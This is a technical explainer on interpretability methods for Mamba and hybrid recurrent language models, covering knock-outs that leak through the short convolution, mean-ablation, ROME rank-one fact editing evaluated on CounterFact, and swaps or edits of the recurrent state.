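In a Mamba layer, the write at token $k$ contributes $\tilde\alpha_{q,k}\,x_k$ to the read $y_q$, where $x_k$ is the convolution output at token $k$ and $\tilde\alpha_{q,k}$ is the weight from the unrolled recurrence. In early experiments on Mamba-2.8b, Sharma and colleagues subtracted this contribution from $y_q$, but the model could often still refer to token $k$, both when copying text and when recalling facts. They give no figures, but attribute this to the convolution, which mixes the input $a_k$ into $x_{k+1}$, $x_{k+2}$ and $x_{k+3}$ as well as $x_k$. The writes at the next three tokens therefore also carry information from $a_k$ into the state, and the subtraction doesn't remove them.

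### How much gets past the subtraction

Take a layer with one channel and one state entry, where the write equals the convolution output and the read equals the state. The decay factor is 0.9, and there is no non-linearity. The convolution gives a weight of 0.5 to the current token and 0.5 to the one before. The input is 2 at token 1 and 0 afterwards, so the convolution output is 1 at token 1 and 1 again at token 2. At token 4 the state is

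$$0.9^3\cdot 1 + 0.9^2\cdot 1 = 0.729 + 0.81 = 1.539 .$$

All of it comes from the input at token 1. Subtracting the direct term removes 0.729 and leaves 0.81, which is 53 per cent.

Waiting longer doesn't help, because with a constant decay factor both terms shrink at the same rate. A wider convolution makes the leak worse. With four weights of 0.25, 79 per cent remains. If the convolution puts all its weight on the previous token, the subtraction removes nothing. Layer 39 of mamba-370m handles names roughly this way.

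Knocking out a whole subject leaks less than knocking out one token, because the subtraction also covers most of the neighbors. Suppose the subject has two tokens, each with an input of 2. At token 5 the state is 2.924, and subtracting both tokens' contributions leaves 0.81, or 28 per cent. But all of the remainder comes from the subject's last token, which matters most for recalling facts, and 53 per cent of that token's own contribution still gets through.

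Token $k$ also influences the layer through its decay factor $A_k$, which multiplies everything stored earlier. If $A_k$ is 0.1, the token shrinks the older content to 10 per cent of its size, and subtracting the token's contribution doesn't reverse this.

*Beyond State Capacity* shows that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the step size, which sets both the decay of the state and the strength of the write. Two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read a person's name and then had to find that person's phone number in a list. Putting a marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. The researchers then copied the step sizes at the phone number's roughly ten tokens from the marked prompt into the unmarked one, and accuracy rose nearly as high as with the marker. A word can therefore affect the answer by changing how strongly later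 tokens are written to the state and how much the state decays at each of them. Subtracting the word's own contribution from the final read would not remove this effect.

### Why SiLU prevents an exact correction

Also subtracting the part of $a_k$ that reaches the state through the next three tokens does not fix the problem, because the layer applies SiLU to the convolution's sum before the result reaches the state, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. The subtraction would work if the convolution fed the state directly.

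Suppose token $k$ contributes 1 to the sum at token $k+1$, and token $k+1$ contributes another 1. The output is SiLU(2) = 1.76. Without token $k$ it would be SiLU(1) = 0.73, so token $k$ seems to account for 1.03. By the same reasoning, so does token $k+1$, but the two shares then total 2.06, which is more than the whole output. If token $k+1$ contributes −1 instead, the same input from token $k$ changes the output by only 0.27. Token $k$'s share depends on what its neighbors contribute, so there is no uniquely correct amount to subtract.

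We can still choose a rule for dividing SiLU's output among the tokens. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* writes SiLU as the sum multiplied by its sigmoid and treats the sigmoid as a fixed factor. In the first example each token then gets 0.88, and the shares add up to 1.76. Multiplying the recurrence by this factor and by the convolution's weights gives a new entry for each pair of tokens, which includes the delayed routes. The researchers tested the parts of this formula by using the resulting maps to separate objects from the background in images, with a vision version of Mamba. Leaving out the convolution lowered pixel accuracy from 79.6 to 70.0 per cent, while leaving out SiLU lowered it only to 79.3. A correction that includes the convolution and handles SiLU crudely might therefore close most of the leak, although image segmentation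 is a very different task from factual recall.

*LaTIM* (2025) also divides Mamba's computation into contributions from one token to another, with a small approximation error, and offers an exact variant. Exact contributions describe the computation more accurately, but deleting one is still not the same as removing the token. In the formulation with a fixed sigmoid, for example, the sigmoid, the decay factors and the write directions were all computed with token $k$ present.

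### Replacing the token's input by its mean

Sharma and colleagues stopped trying to block single paths and instead blocked the paths from a token to all later tokens. They replaced the convolution input $a_k$ with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Since the convolution and the state are both downstream of $a_k$, neither receives information specific to the token. This stops the leak and also replaces the token's effect on the decay with that of an average input. The output gate and the residual stream keep their normal values.

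They did this for 700 facts from six relations, in windows of ten layers, and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

| Tokens replaced | Where the probability fell |
|---|---|
| All tokens outside the subject | Early to middle layers, by up to 50% |
| All subject tokens | The earliest layers, and again around layers 43 to 48 |
| Only the subject's last token | Around layers 20 and 21, and more weakly in the late layers |

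They think Mamba assembles the subject from its tokens in the earliest layers, must recognize it by about layer 20 to recall facts about it, and passes the result on around layers 43 to 48. The last step matches the late site they found by patching. The layer numbers are approximate, because a window centered on layer 20 runs from about layer 15 to layer 25.

The experiment provides little evidence about the last position alone. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", replacing the input at "Jordan" also keeps information about him from reaching "professionally". If the answer gets worse, the computation at "played" may have depended directly on information from "Jordan", or on something computed at "professionally". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

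The replacement also affects token $k$ itself, because $a_k$ feeds the layer's read at that token as well as at later ones. The dip around layers 20 and 21 could therefore mean that the model recalls the fact using reads at the subject's last token, and that no information moves to another token at that depth. Keeping the read at that token at its normal value during the replacement would distinguish this explanation from one in which information moves to later tokens.

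### Deleting single entries in three kinds of Mamba

Endy and colleagues argue instead that single paths can be blocked. They treated the weights $\tilde\alpha_{q,k}$ as an attention matrix, set chosen entries to zero, and reported that this simple method reproduces the results of knock-outs in transformers. In an experiment on 672 facts, they cut the last token off from the subject, and also from other tokens, in windows of nine layers.

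The dependence on the subject, which all the Mamba models share with GPT-2, is strongest at roughly 70 per cent of the model's depth. In Mamba-2.8b that would be about layer 45, inside the range where mean-ablation had its late effect. (The match is a little loose, since Endy and colleagues label a window by its first layer and Sharma and colleagues by its center.)

Other tokens mattered in different ways:

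- Words expressing the relation mattered in the earliest layers of GPT-2, but only in the later layers of the Mamba models.
- The first token mattered a great deal in GPT-2 and very little in the Mamba models.
- The last token's connection to itself mattered in the original Mamba and Falcon Mamba, but hardly at all in Mamba-2 or the transformers.

Llama 3 and Mistral models mostly behaved like GPT-2 for the first and last tokens, so these differences seem to separate the two families.

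The result for the first token appears to conflict with *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026), which plotted the hidden attention of Falcon Mamba and found that it concentrates increasingly on the first token in deeper layers. Both findings can be true, because the attention weight measures how much the first token adds to a read, while a knock-out measures how much the answer depends on that addition. In a transformer, deleting a large weight also inflates all the others, which doesn't happen in Mamba.

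#### Slow and fast channels

Endy and colleagues also repeated the knock-out from the subject to the last token in only some of the channels. They ranked the channels by learned decay rate and compared the slowest-decaying third with the fastest-decaying third. Deleting the entries in the slowest third did about as much damage as deleting them in every channel, while deleting them in the fastest third did little or none.

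Much of this follows from the decay itself, since a fast channel has almost nothing left to delete by the end of the prompt. The result is still useful because it lets researchers use the weights alone to find the channels that carry a subject to the end of a prompt. This was not guaranteed, since the ranking ignores the step size, which varies with the token and could have overridden the learned rates. The slow and fast channels behaved more alike for relation words and the last token, which are usually closer to the point where the model answers.

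#### A cut that makes the model more certain

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token off from itself in the final nine layers of the original Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however likely the answer had been before. By blocking one layer at a time, they traced the rise to the last layer alone. Falcon Mamba showed a similar rise. They call the result surprising and do not explain it.

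One possibility is that the last layer normally makes the model less confident. The model gets all 672 facts right, so any change that strengthens its first choice will raise the probability of the correct answer. The final normalization could have this effect, since removing a large vector from the residual stream makes everything else in it relatively larger. Running the same cut on facts that the model gets wrong would test this idea. If the cut merely sharpens the prediction, the probability of the model's wrong answers should also rise to nearly 1.

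#### How many layers to cut at once

If the window is narrow, the model can get the information in a neighboring layer, so the knock-out may have no measurable effect. Geva and colleagues, for example, found no significant effect in GPT-2 when they cut off the relation words in one layer at a time. A wide window does more damage but makes it harder to tell where the information crosses.

Endy and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 15 layers on Mamba models of several sizes. The subject's effect stayed at the same depth at every window size, with short spikes for narrow windows and broad, smooth dips for wide ones. A nine-layer window covers 14 per cent of the layers in Mamba-2.8b but 37.5 per cent in the 24-layer model with 130 million parameters, where it damaged nearly everything. Endy and colleagues recommend narrower windows for smaller models.

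Widening the window addresses the leak that Geva and colleagues describe, in which information crosses in a layer outside the window, but not the leak through the convolution, which occurs in every layer inside it.

### Did the deletion cut the path?

Setting $\tilde\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero removes exactly the amount that Sharma and colleagues subtracted, so the two groups performed the same operation. They judged it differently, and they also measured different things. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model could still refer to the token, while Endy and colleagues measured how much the answer's probability fell. A knock-out that lowers this probability from 0.8 to 0.5 has a clear effect, but the model still gives the right answer.

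A deletion can reproduce the transformer pattern without fully cutting the path. If it removes only half of what a token contributes in each layer, the probability will still fall in the layers that matter, but by less. The transformer pattern is also a weak standard because transformers differ from one another, as Choe and colleagues found with Qwen-based models.

A direct test would delete the entry, change $a_k$ while keeping the layer's other inputs fixed, and check whether $y_q$ changes. If the cut were complete, $y_q$ would stay the same. In the one-channel example, doubling the input at token 1 doubles what is left at token 4, from 0.81 to 1.62. Endy and colleagues do not report such a test. Their method cannot examine operations that act on each token independently, and they list the convolution as one of these, although it moves information between tokens.

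The leak affects some of their results more than others. The late dependence on the subject is the most reliable, because mean-ablation, which has no such leak, also showed an effect at a similar depth. The measured size of the effect is less certain. It will usually be too small, but convolution weights can be negative, so the direct and delayed terms can partly cancel, and removing only one can overstate the effect. The sizes can't safely be compared with those for GPT-2, which has no convolution. They also can't safely be compared between layers of a Mamba model, since a layer that shifts its input by one token will seem unimportant however much information it carries.

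Results that show no effect are the weakest evidence. The relation words usually stand just before the last token, within reach of the convolution. If the convolution at "played" carries "professionally" into the read there, deleting the entry between the two words doesn't remove it. This could be why Endy and colleagues saw no early dependence on the relation in Mamba, whereas mean-ablating the same kind of words in early and middle layers lowered the probability by up to 50 per cent. The other explanation is that the relation words first influence one another and reach the last token later. The published experiments don't settle which is right.

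The convolution has the opposite effect on the connection from the last token to itself. Deleting that connection also removes what the convolution brought in from the previous three tokens, so part of the original Mamba's apparent dependence on its last token may be dependence on those three. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2 also has a convolution and shows little of this dependence.

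The path left open, through the short convolution, may be the main one for some tasks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cites causal evidence that Mamba performs induction through this convolution rather than through the selective state update.

### Choosing a knock-out

A third method combines the precision of entry deletion with the complete block of mean-ablation. To cut the path from token $k$ to the last token:

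1. Run the prompt normally and save the reads $y$ at every token in the layers of interest.
2. Run it again, replacing $a_k$ with its mean in those layers.
3. In the second run, hold the reads at all tokens before the last one at their saved values.

Only the last token then reads from a state without token $k$. Every earlier token keeps its normal value, as in the transformer version. SiLU causes no difficulty because the layer recomputes its output, so there is no need to divide a sum into shares. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Endy and colleagues tried this, but the path patching that Wang and colleagues used on mamba-130m uses the same principle.

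The earlier example shows how the methods differ. The table gives the reads, with a mean input of 0.

| Intervention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.9 | 1.71 | 1.539 |
| Delete the entry from token 1 to token 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.71 | 0.81 |
| Replace the input at token 1 by its mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it and hold the reads at tokens 1 to 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.71 | 0 |

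Mean-ablation is the right way to test whether anything later in the text depends on a token's information from a group of layers. Entry deletion is convenient for scanning many pairs of tokens or treating groups of channels separately, but finding no effect is not evidence that the path is unimportant. Claims about the last position are best tested with the earlier reads held fixed.

Holding them deliberately leaves one route open, since the tokens in between can still pass on information about token $k$. To estimate how much information takes this route, one can compare the result with a mean-ablation that holds only the read at token $k$. If the second intervention does much more damage, the information reaches the last token mostly through the tokens in between.

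## Editing a learned fact in the weights of Mamba

To make a Mamba model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England" instead of "France" in every later prompt, one has to edit its weights. A change to the recurrent state would affect only the current text, because the next prompt starts from an empty state. The best-known method for this kind of weight editing is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues developed for transformers alongside causal tracing. Sharma and colleagues then applied it to Mamba-2.8b.

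### A matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat a weight matrix $W$ as a store of pairs. Given an input vector $k$, the key, the matrix returns $Wk$, the value. (These keys and values have nothing to do with those in attention.) Put all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the values as the columns of $V$. There are usually far more keys than the matrix can match exactly, so Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the best compromise, the $W$ that minimizes the squared error $\|WK-V\|^2$. That $W$ satisfies

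$$W KK^\top = VK^\top .$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should return a chosen value $v_*$ for one key $k_*$, and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible. Adding the requirement $\hat W k_* = v_*$ with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector $\Lambda$, gives

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. With $\Sigma = KK^\top$, the result is

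$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(\Sigma^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^\top\Sigma^{-1}k_*} .$$

Substituting the first formula into $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives the second. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one edit. Since $V$ has dropped out, one doesn't need to know what the matrix already stores, only $\Sigma$, the uncentered covariance of the keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it in advance from a sample of Wikipedia text. (They call it $C$, but in Mamba that letter stands for the read direction.) Gated DeltaNet updates its state with the delta rule, which corrects a stored value in a similar way.

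### What the covariance protects

The edit changes the output for any other key $k$ by

$$(\hat W-W)\,k = (v_*-Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top\Sigma^{-1}k}{k_*^\top\Sigma^{-1}k_*} .$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit does not affect. Of all the updates that produce $v_*$ for $k_*$, this one causes the smallest total squared change over the sampled keys. This holds even if training has not found the exact least-squares solution.

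Suppose keys have two coordinates, with covariance $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. The first coordinate is large in ordinary text and the second rarely is. The subject's key is $(1,1)$. The table gives the fraction of the intended change that each of three keys receives, first from an update that ignores the covariance and then from ROME.

| Key | Without the covariance | With the covariance |
|---|---|---|
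| $(1,1)$, the subject | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$, common in ordinary text | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| $(0,1)$, rare in ordinary text | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The covariance protects the outputs for common keys by basing the edit on whatever is unusual about the subject, so it offers little protection to another subject that is unusual in the same way. It protects only the output of this one matrix, and a small change there may grow in later layers.

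An attacker who has the matrix from before and after the edit can also find out which subject was edited. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that every row of the update is a multiple of $k_*^\top\Sigma^{-1}$, so the attacker can compare the edited key with the keys of candidate subjects.

### Finding the key and the value

The key is the input to the matrix at the last token of the subject. This vector also depends on the text before the subject, so Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short texts that end with the subject. In each text, the model generates the 2 to 10 random tokens that come before the subject.

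To find the value, a trial vector replaces the matrix's output at the subject's last token. Gradient descent adjusts this vector, with the weights frozen, to reduce a loss with two terms. The first is the negative log probability of the new answer ("England", in the Macron example), averaged over the random prefixes. The second penalizes any change in what the model predicts after "Emmanuel Macron is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same person. The closed-form update then inserts the pair into the matrix.

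The prefixes vary the text before the subject, but the text after it always comes from the one prompt being edited. The evaluation therefore has to test whether the edit also works with other wordings.

### Three matrices instead of one

In a transformer, Meng and colleagues edit the second matrix of an MLP, the down-projection, whose output goes straight into the residual stream. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing all three large projection matrices in a block. $W_a$ feeds the convolution and the state, $W_g$ feeds the output gate, and $W_o$ produces the block's output.

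| Matrix | Key at the subject's last token | Value that the edit sets | How the edit reaches later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | Normalized residual stream | Convolution input $a$ | Through this layer's convolution and state, and through the layers above |
| $W_g$ | Normalized residual stream | Output gate, before SiLU | Only through the layers above |
| $W_o$ | Gated read, $y \odot g$ | Block output $o$ | Only through the layers above |

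An edit to $W_a$ changes what the layer writes into the state at the subject and how much older content it discards there. The convolution also mixes this change with the words that follow the subject, which alters the next three writes.

A weight matrix acts at every token, so an edit also has a small effect on tokens that resemble the subject even slightly. With $W_a$, these unintended changes enter the state and can add up over a long text until they decay. With the other two matrices, they stay at their own positions until a higher layer carries them to later positions. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.

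An edit to $W_g$ can only rescale what the layer reads at the subject. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so the gate can reverse a channel's sign only weakly, and no gate value makes a difference where the read is close to zero. An edit to $W_o$ avoids these limits because it can add any vector to the residual stream. In that respect, $W_o$ is the closest match to a transformer's down-projection.

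The key for $W_o$ contains the read, which carries traces of everything earlier in the text. If a subject first appears thousands of tokens into a document, its key may differ noticeably from an average taken after 2 to 10 tokens, which would weaken the edit. This also seems to be untested.

### The sweep over 2,000 cases

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test edits that a model should find hard to accept. Each of its 21,919 records asks for a false answer that the model considers unlikely beforehand, and typically includes two rephrased prompts and ten prompts about similar subjects. Sharma and colleagues used the first 2,000 records and edited each of the three matrices at a range of layers. They scored the edits in three ways:

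- Efficacy is the share of cases in which the new answer becomes more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on rephrased prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other presidents, for which the correct answer remains more probable than the inserted one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low value pulls it down sharply. An edit with 100 per cent efficacy, 100 per cent generalization and 10 per cent specificity scores only 25. All three measures compare just two answers, so an edit can succeed even if the model's most likely answer is something else.

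Meng and colleagues' results for transformers show what the numbers look like before and after an edit:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
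| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

The right baseline for specificity is the unedited model's score rather than 100, because that model already gets some of these prompts wrong. In GPT-2 XL, ROME lowered specificity by less than 3 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by nearly 38.

Sharma and colleagues plotted the scores for Mamba-2.8b by layer. All three matrices reached high overall scores over a range of early to middle layers. $W_o$ was the best site, with better generalization than the others and competitive specificity. For comparison, they edited the down-projection of Pythia-2.8b on the same records. They concluded that $W_o$ can be edited over a range of layers, much like the down-projection in Pythia and the GPT models.

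Edits to the three matrices failed in different places. In the early layers, edits to $W_a$ generalized poorly, while edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ generalized well. $W_a$ and $W_g$ have the same input, and therefore the same key and covariance, so the difference between them must come from what happens after the matrix. The convolution may be the cause, because it mixes an edited $a$ with the next few words before SiLU, and those words differ between the edited prompt and its paraphrases. But the same mixing happens in the middle layers, where edits to $W_a$ did well, so it can't be the full explanation.

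For $W_g$ and $W_o$, generalization and the overall score fell when the edit was made after about layer 43. These edits change the residual stream at the subject, and a higher layer must still carry the change to the end of the prompt. In the knock-out experiments, that step happened around layers 43 to 48, so an edit much above those layers is made too late to be carried forward.

Efficacy and generalization also dropped suddenly for $W_g$ at some middle layers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gate may be unreliable there but do not identify a cause. If the layer reads little of use at the subject's last token, rescaling what it reads may not be enough to produce the new answer. This could be tested by comparing the size of the reads in the layers where the scores dropped with the size in neighboring layers.

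### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues presented ROME partly as a test of their causal traces. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers. Generalization peaked at layer 18, close to where the traces had peaked. Both peaks come from averages over many facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 individual facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with a strong tracing effect for that fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this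 to 94.8 per cent.

Those percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME closed more than 96 per cent of the possible gap in probability at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for the traces to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used another model, another dataset or other editing methods. They also tried erasing a fact, reinforcing it, restoring the answer the model gives for a corrupted subject, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt like those used in tracing. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variance.

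They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. On this view, tracing shows where the information is during a normal run, but doesn't establish which layers can be edited to store a new fact. They still credit tracing with correctly identifying the last token of the subject, where edits do work better on average.

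The tracing and editing results for Mamba only partly agree. $W_o$ was the best matrix to edit, and it produces the block output, which had the strongest effect at the early site. The fall after layer 43 also fits the division between lower and upper layers. But edits to $W_g$ were unreliable, even though the gate came closest to behaving like a transformer's MLPs in the traces. Edits to $W_a$ worked over a wide range of layers, even though the read, which $W_a$ feeds, had little or no effect at the early site. This result conflicts less with tracing because editing $W_a$ also changes the state, which the traces did not test.

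All of these comparisons are between averages, and Hase and colleagues found this kind of agreement misleading. Sharma and colleagues cite their work but did not repeat the fact-by-fact analysis. That would require tracing each of several hundred facts in Mamba, editing each at every layer, and checking whether a fact's own trace predicts its best layer better than the average trace does. Until someone runs this test, sweeping over layers is a safer way to choose an edit site in Mamba than relying on a trace.

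### A new fact or a new phrase

High scores on CounterFact also don't establish what the edit has changed. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue that ROME changes which words follow which, and that this doesn't amount to changing knowledge. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome. The edited model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

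Niu and colleagues then tested this systematically on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. They used 937 edits about capitals to check whether the reverse statement also changed, and 568 edits about people's fields of work to check whether the person's occupation changed to match. The edits succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, but the reverse statements and occupations changed correctly much less often. They also cite earlier work on questions that require a further step, such as naming the city where someone studied after an edit to their university. Editing methods succeeded on about 50 per cent of those questions, compared with 90 per cent of simple paraphrases.

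CounterFact would not reveal most of these failures, because its paraphrases keep the exact name of the subject. The failures follow from the formula for ROME's update, which changes an output only when the input resembles the stored key. In "Rome is the capital of", Canada has not appeared by the time the model must answer, so no input resembles the key. "Tooth pain" triggers the edit only if the model represents the phrase much as it represents "toothache" at that layer.

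How much we can learn about knowledge from this depends on how the unedited model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in one direction, and they regard a statement and its reverse as separately stored associations. If they are right, we should not expect one edit to change both. This explanation works less well for synonyms, since a person who believed that lawyers treat toothaches would also believe that they treat tooth pain.

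Nobody appears to have run Niu and colleagues' tests on an edited Mamba model. There is no mathematical reason to expect better results, since the update to $W_o$ has the same form and responds to the same kind of key. An experiment in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) points the same way, although it changed activations, not weights. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another inside several Mamba models and a hybrid. In one kind of test, the prompt implied a country without naming it, and the answer depended on that country. Replacing Brazil with Mexico should have made the answer "Spanish", but in tests like this the models often gave the inserted concept itself, here "Mexico". This suggests that it is easier to make a model more likely to say a word than to get it to reason with what the word stands for.

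### Many edits at once, and other architectures

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that applying it repeatedly can make a transformer collapse, which a revised version, r-ROME, addresses. *MEMOIR* (2025) describes two methods for making more edits. MEMIT spreads each update over several layers and can insert thousands of facts, and AlphaEdit adds a projection that keeps new edits from disturbing earlier ones. These methods may work less well in use than in tests. According to Guo and colleagues, edits on the QAEdit benchmark can fail more often when the questions are natural, when the model writes its answer freely, or when the edits come one after another.

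The only published test of many edits in Mamba seems to be in an appendix to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* by Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025). They adapted MEMIT to Mamba-2.8b and inserted 36 false statements about the order of the months, four at a time. For example, they changed the answer to "January is followed eight months later by the month of" from the correct "September" to "August", "July" or "June". Before editing, the representations of the twelve months formed a ring at the output of layer 38. Editing distorted the ring, and more so when the false answer was further from the true one.

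In Llama 3, a transformer, the same edits also lowered accuracy on a reasoning benchmark, and larger errors again lowered it more. Nishi and colleagues could not run that benchmark on Mamba-2.8b because the model was not trained to follow instructions. The Mamba result therefore shows that the edits changed the geometry of the months, but not that the model lost any ability. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the distortion is unavoidable, because changing a month's answer requires moving its representation relative to the others. The 36 edits also involve only twelve subjects, so they are a poor guide to the effects of editing thousands of unrelated facts.

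Sharma and colleagues' sweep also can't show whether an edited Mamba model still writes well about the subject, because it scored only the probabilities of two answers. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare passages from edited versions of GPT-2 XL. The volunteers found ROME's passages more consistent with the new fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic measures had missed this loss of fluency.

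No rank-one edits of learned facts in Mamba-2, RWKV-7, Gated DeltaNet or a hybrid model appear to have been published as of early December 2026. Work on editing still concentrates on transformers, and *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) lists the omission of newer architectures such as Mamba among its limitations. RWKV-7 and most hybrids have feed-forward layers, where ROME originally made its edits, so one could edit the same fact there and in a recurrent layer's output projection and compare the results. In hybrids whose feed-forward layers are split into experts, with only some processing each token, the edit would have to go into an expert that the model uses for the fact's subject.

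## Changing the state itself: whole swaps and single writes

An edit to the recurrent state lasts at most until the current text ends, whereas an edit to the weights persists. A state edit can replace everything the model carries forward, or only what one token added to one layer.

### Swapping everything the model carries forward

A whole-state swap makes the model continue one text with the memory of another:

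1. Run the donor prompt up to the chosen token, and copy every layer's recurrent state and convolution buffer.
2. Run the recipient prompt up to the matching token.
3. Overwrite the recipient's states and buffers with the copies.
4. Continue both runs with the same text, usually a question, and compare the answers.

In a purely recurrent model such as Mamba, only the states and buffers pass from one token to the next. If we replace all of them in the recipient run with those from the donor run, the recipient must continue exactly as the donor does. This makes a full swap a good test of the code, but to learn something about the model, we have to swap only some layers.

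As with any state patch, copying the state without the convolution buffers corrupts the next three writes in each layer. Ending both prompts with the same words fixes this only in the first layer, because the convolution's inputs in higher layers depend on the earlier text.

In a hybrid model, a whole swap must also move the attention layers' stored keys and values, or the model can still look up the exact words of the recipient's prompt. The next token needs the right position number too, which *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* sets to follow on from whichever text supplied the keys and values.

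The same paper warns of a bug that produces no error message. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only if the next input is a single token. If the question arrives as a block of several tokens, the layer ignores the restored state and starts from zeros. In one model, the logits were identical with and without the restored state. When the researchers fed in the question one token at a time, the logits differed by up to 12.1.

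### Taking each memory from a different text

An experiment can also leave the attention cache behind on purpose. In one such experiment, researchers wrote pairs of contexts, each with a small dictionary and an instruction to answer only in a certain language. They combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent states and convolution buffers from the other, then asked the model for a dictionary entry.

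| Model | Value came from the attention side | Language came from the recurrent side |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 95–96% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100% | 99–100% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 100% | 87–89% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100% | 71–72% |

This is better evidence than deleting one of the two memories, because both memories come from real texts. The division is less strict in the largest Falcon model, where the attention cache alone produced the requested language in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent in Falcon-H1-3B.

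The swap shows which memory the model uses for each part of the answer, but not what else that memory contains. With only the attention cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language in 90 per cent of cases, yet it almost never answered ordinary questions in that language.

The recurrent state seems to keep the topic of a text better than its exact words. In one test, the models received lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and had to answer whether "sleep" was on the list. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes in 87 per cent of such cases, compared with 10 per cent when the missing word was unrelated to the list. With only the attention cache, it never wrongly answered yes in either case.

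### Replacing one token's write

In Mamba, token $j$ adds the write $u_j = B_jx_j$ to the state, and later tokens shrink it. To exchange it for another write $u'_j$ at a later token $q$, we apply the same decay to the difference and add it:

$$h_q \;\rightarrow\; h_q + \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{q}A_k\Big)\odot(u'_j-u_j).$$

In the earlier example with a decay factor of 0.9, a write of 1 at the first token has shrunk to 0.729 by the fourth. Replacing it with a write of 3 adds 0.729 × 2 = 1.458, which brings the state to 2.187, the same as the donor's. Setting $u'_j$ to zero deletes the write.

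This late correction gives the layer the same state as making the replacement at token $j$ and running the layer forward, because the layer's later decay factors and writes stay the same, as with any state patch. But between $j$ and $q$, the layer has already read the old write and added the result to the residual stream, and the layers above have stored information derived from it. Correcting this layer's state at $q$ changes neither those earlier outputs nor the stored information.

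To find out how the model would have continued without the write, we have to make the change at token $j$ and recompute all the later tokens. A late correction instead tests whether the answer still depends on the information stored in this one layer's state.

Replacing only the write is a narrower edit than replacing the convolution output $x_j$. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced $x_j$ in layer 39 to change names, they also changed the step size and the read direction.

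Deleting a token's write, like a knock-out, doesn't restore what the token erased. To remove the token's whole effect on the state, we have to skip the update at that token.

### Matrix states and the delta rule

In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, each head's state is a matrix $S$. A recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-4B has 32 heads, each with a 128 by 128 matrix, for 524,288 entries in total. A token supplies a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the simplest write adds their outer product $vk^\top$ to the state. A later token with query $q$ reads $Sq$. This read weights each stored value by the overlap between its key and the query, so all the stored pairs except the one being looked up are interference (*The Query Knows What to Forget*, 2026).

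Simple addition causes trouble when a key comes up again. If the state already holds one value for a key, adding a second makes the read return their sum. The delta rule avoids this by first removing what the state holds for the key. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) traces the rule to work by Widrow and colleagues in 1960, which Schlag and colleagues applied to recurrent layers of this kind in 2021. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the state by a decay factor $\alpha$ and then corrects it:

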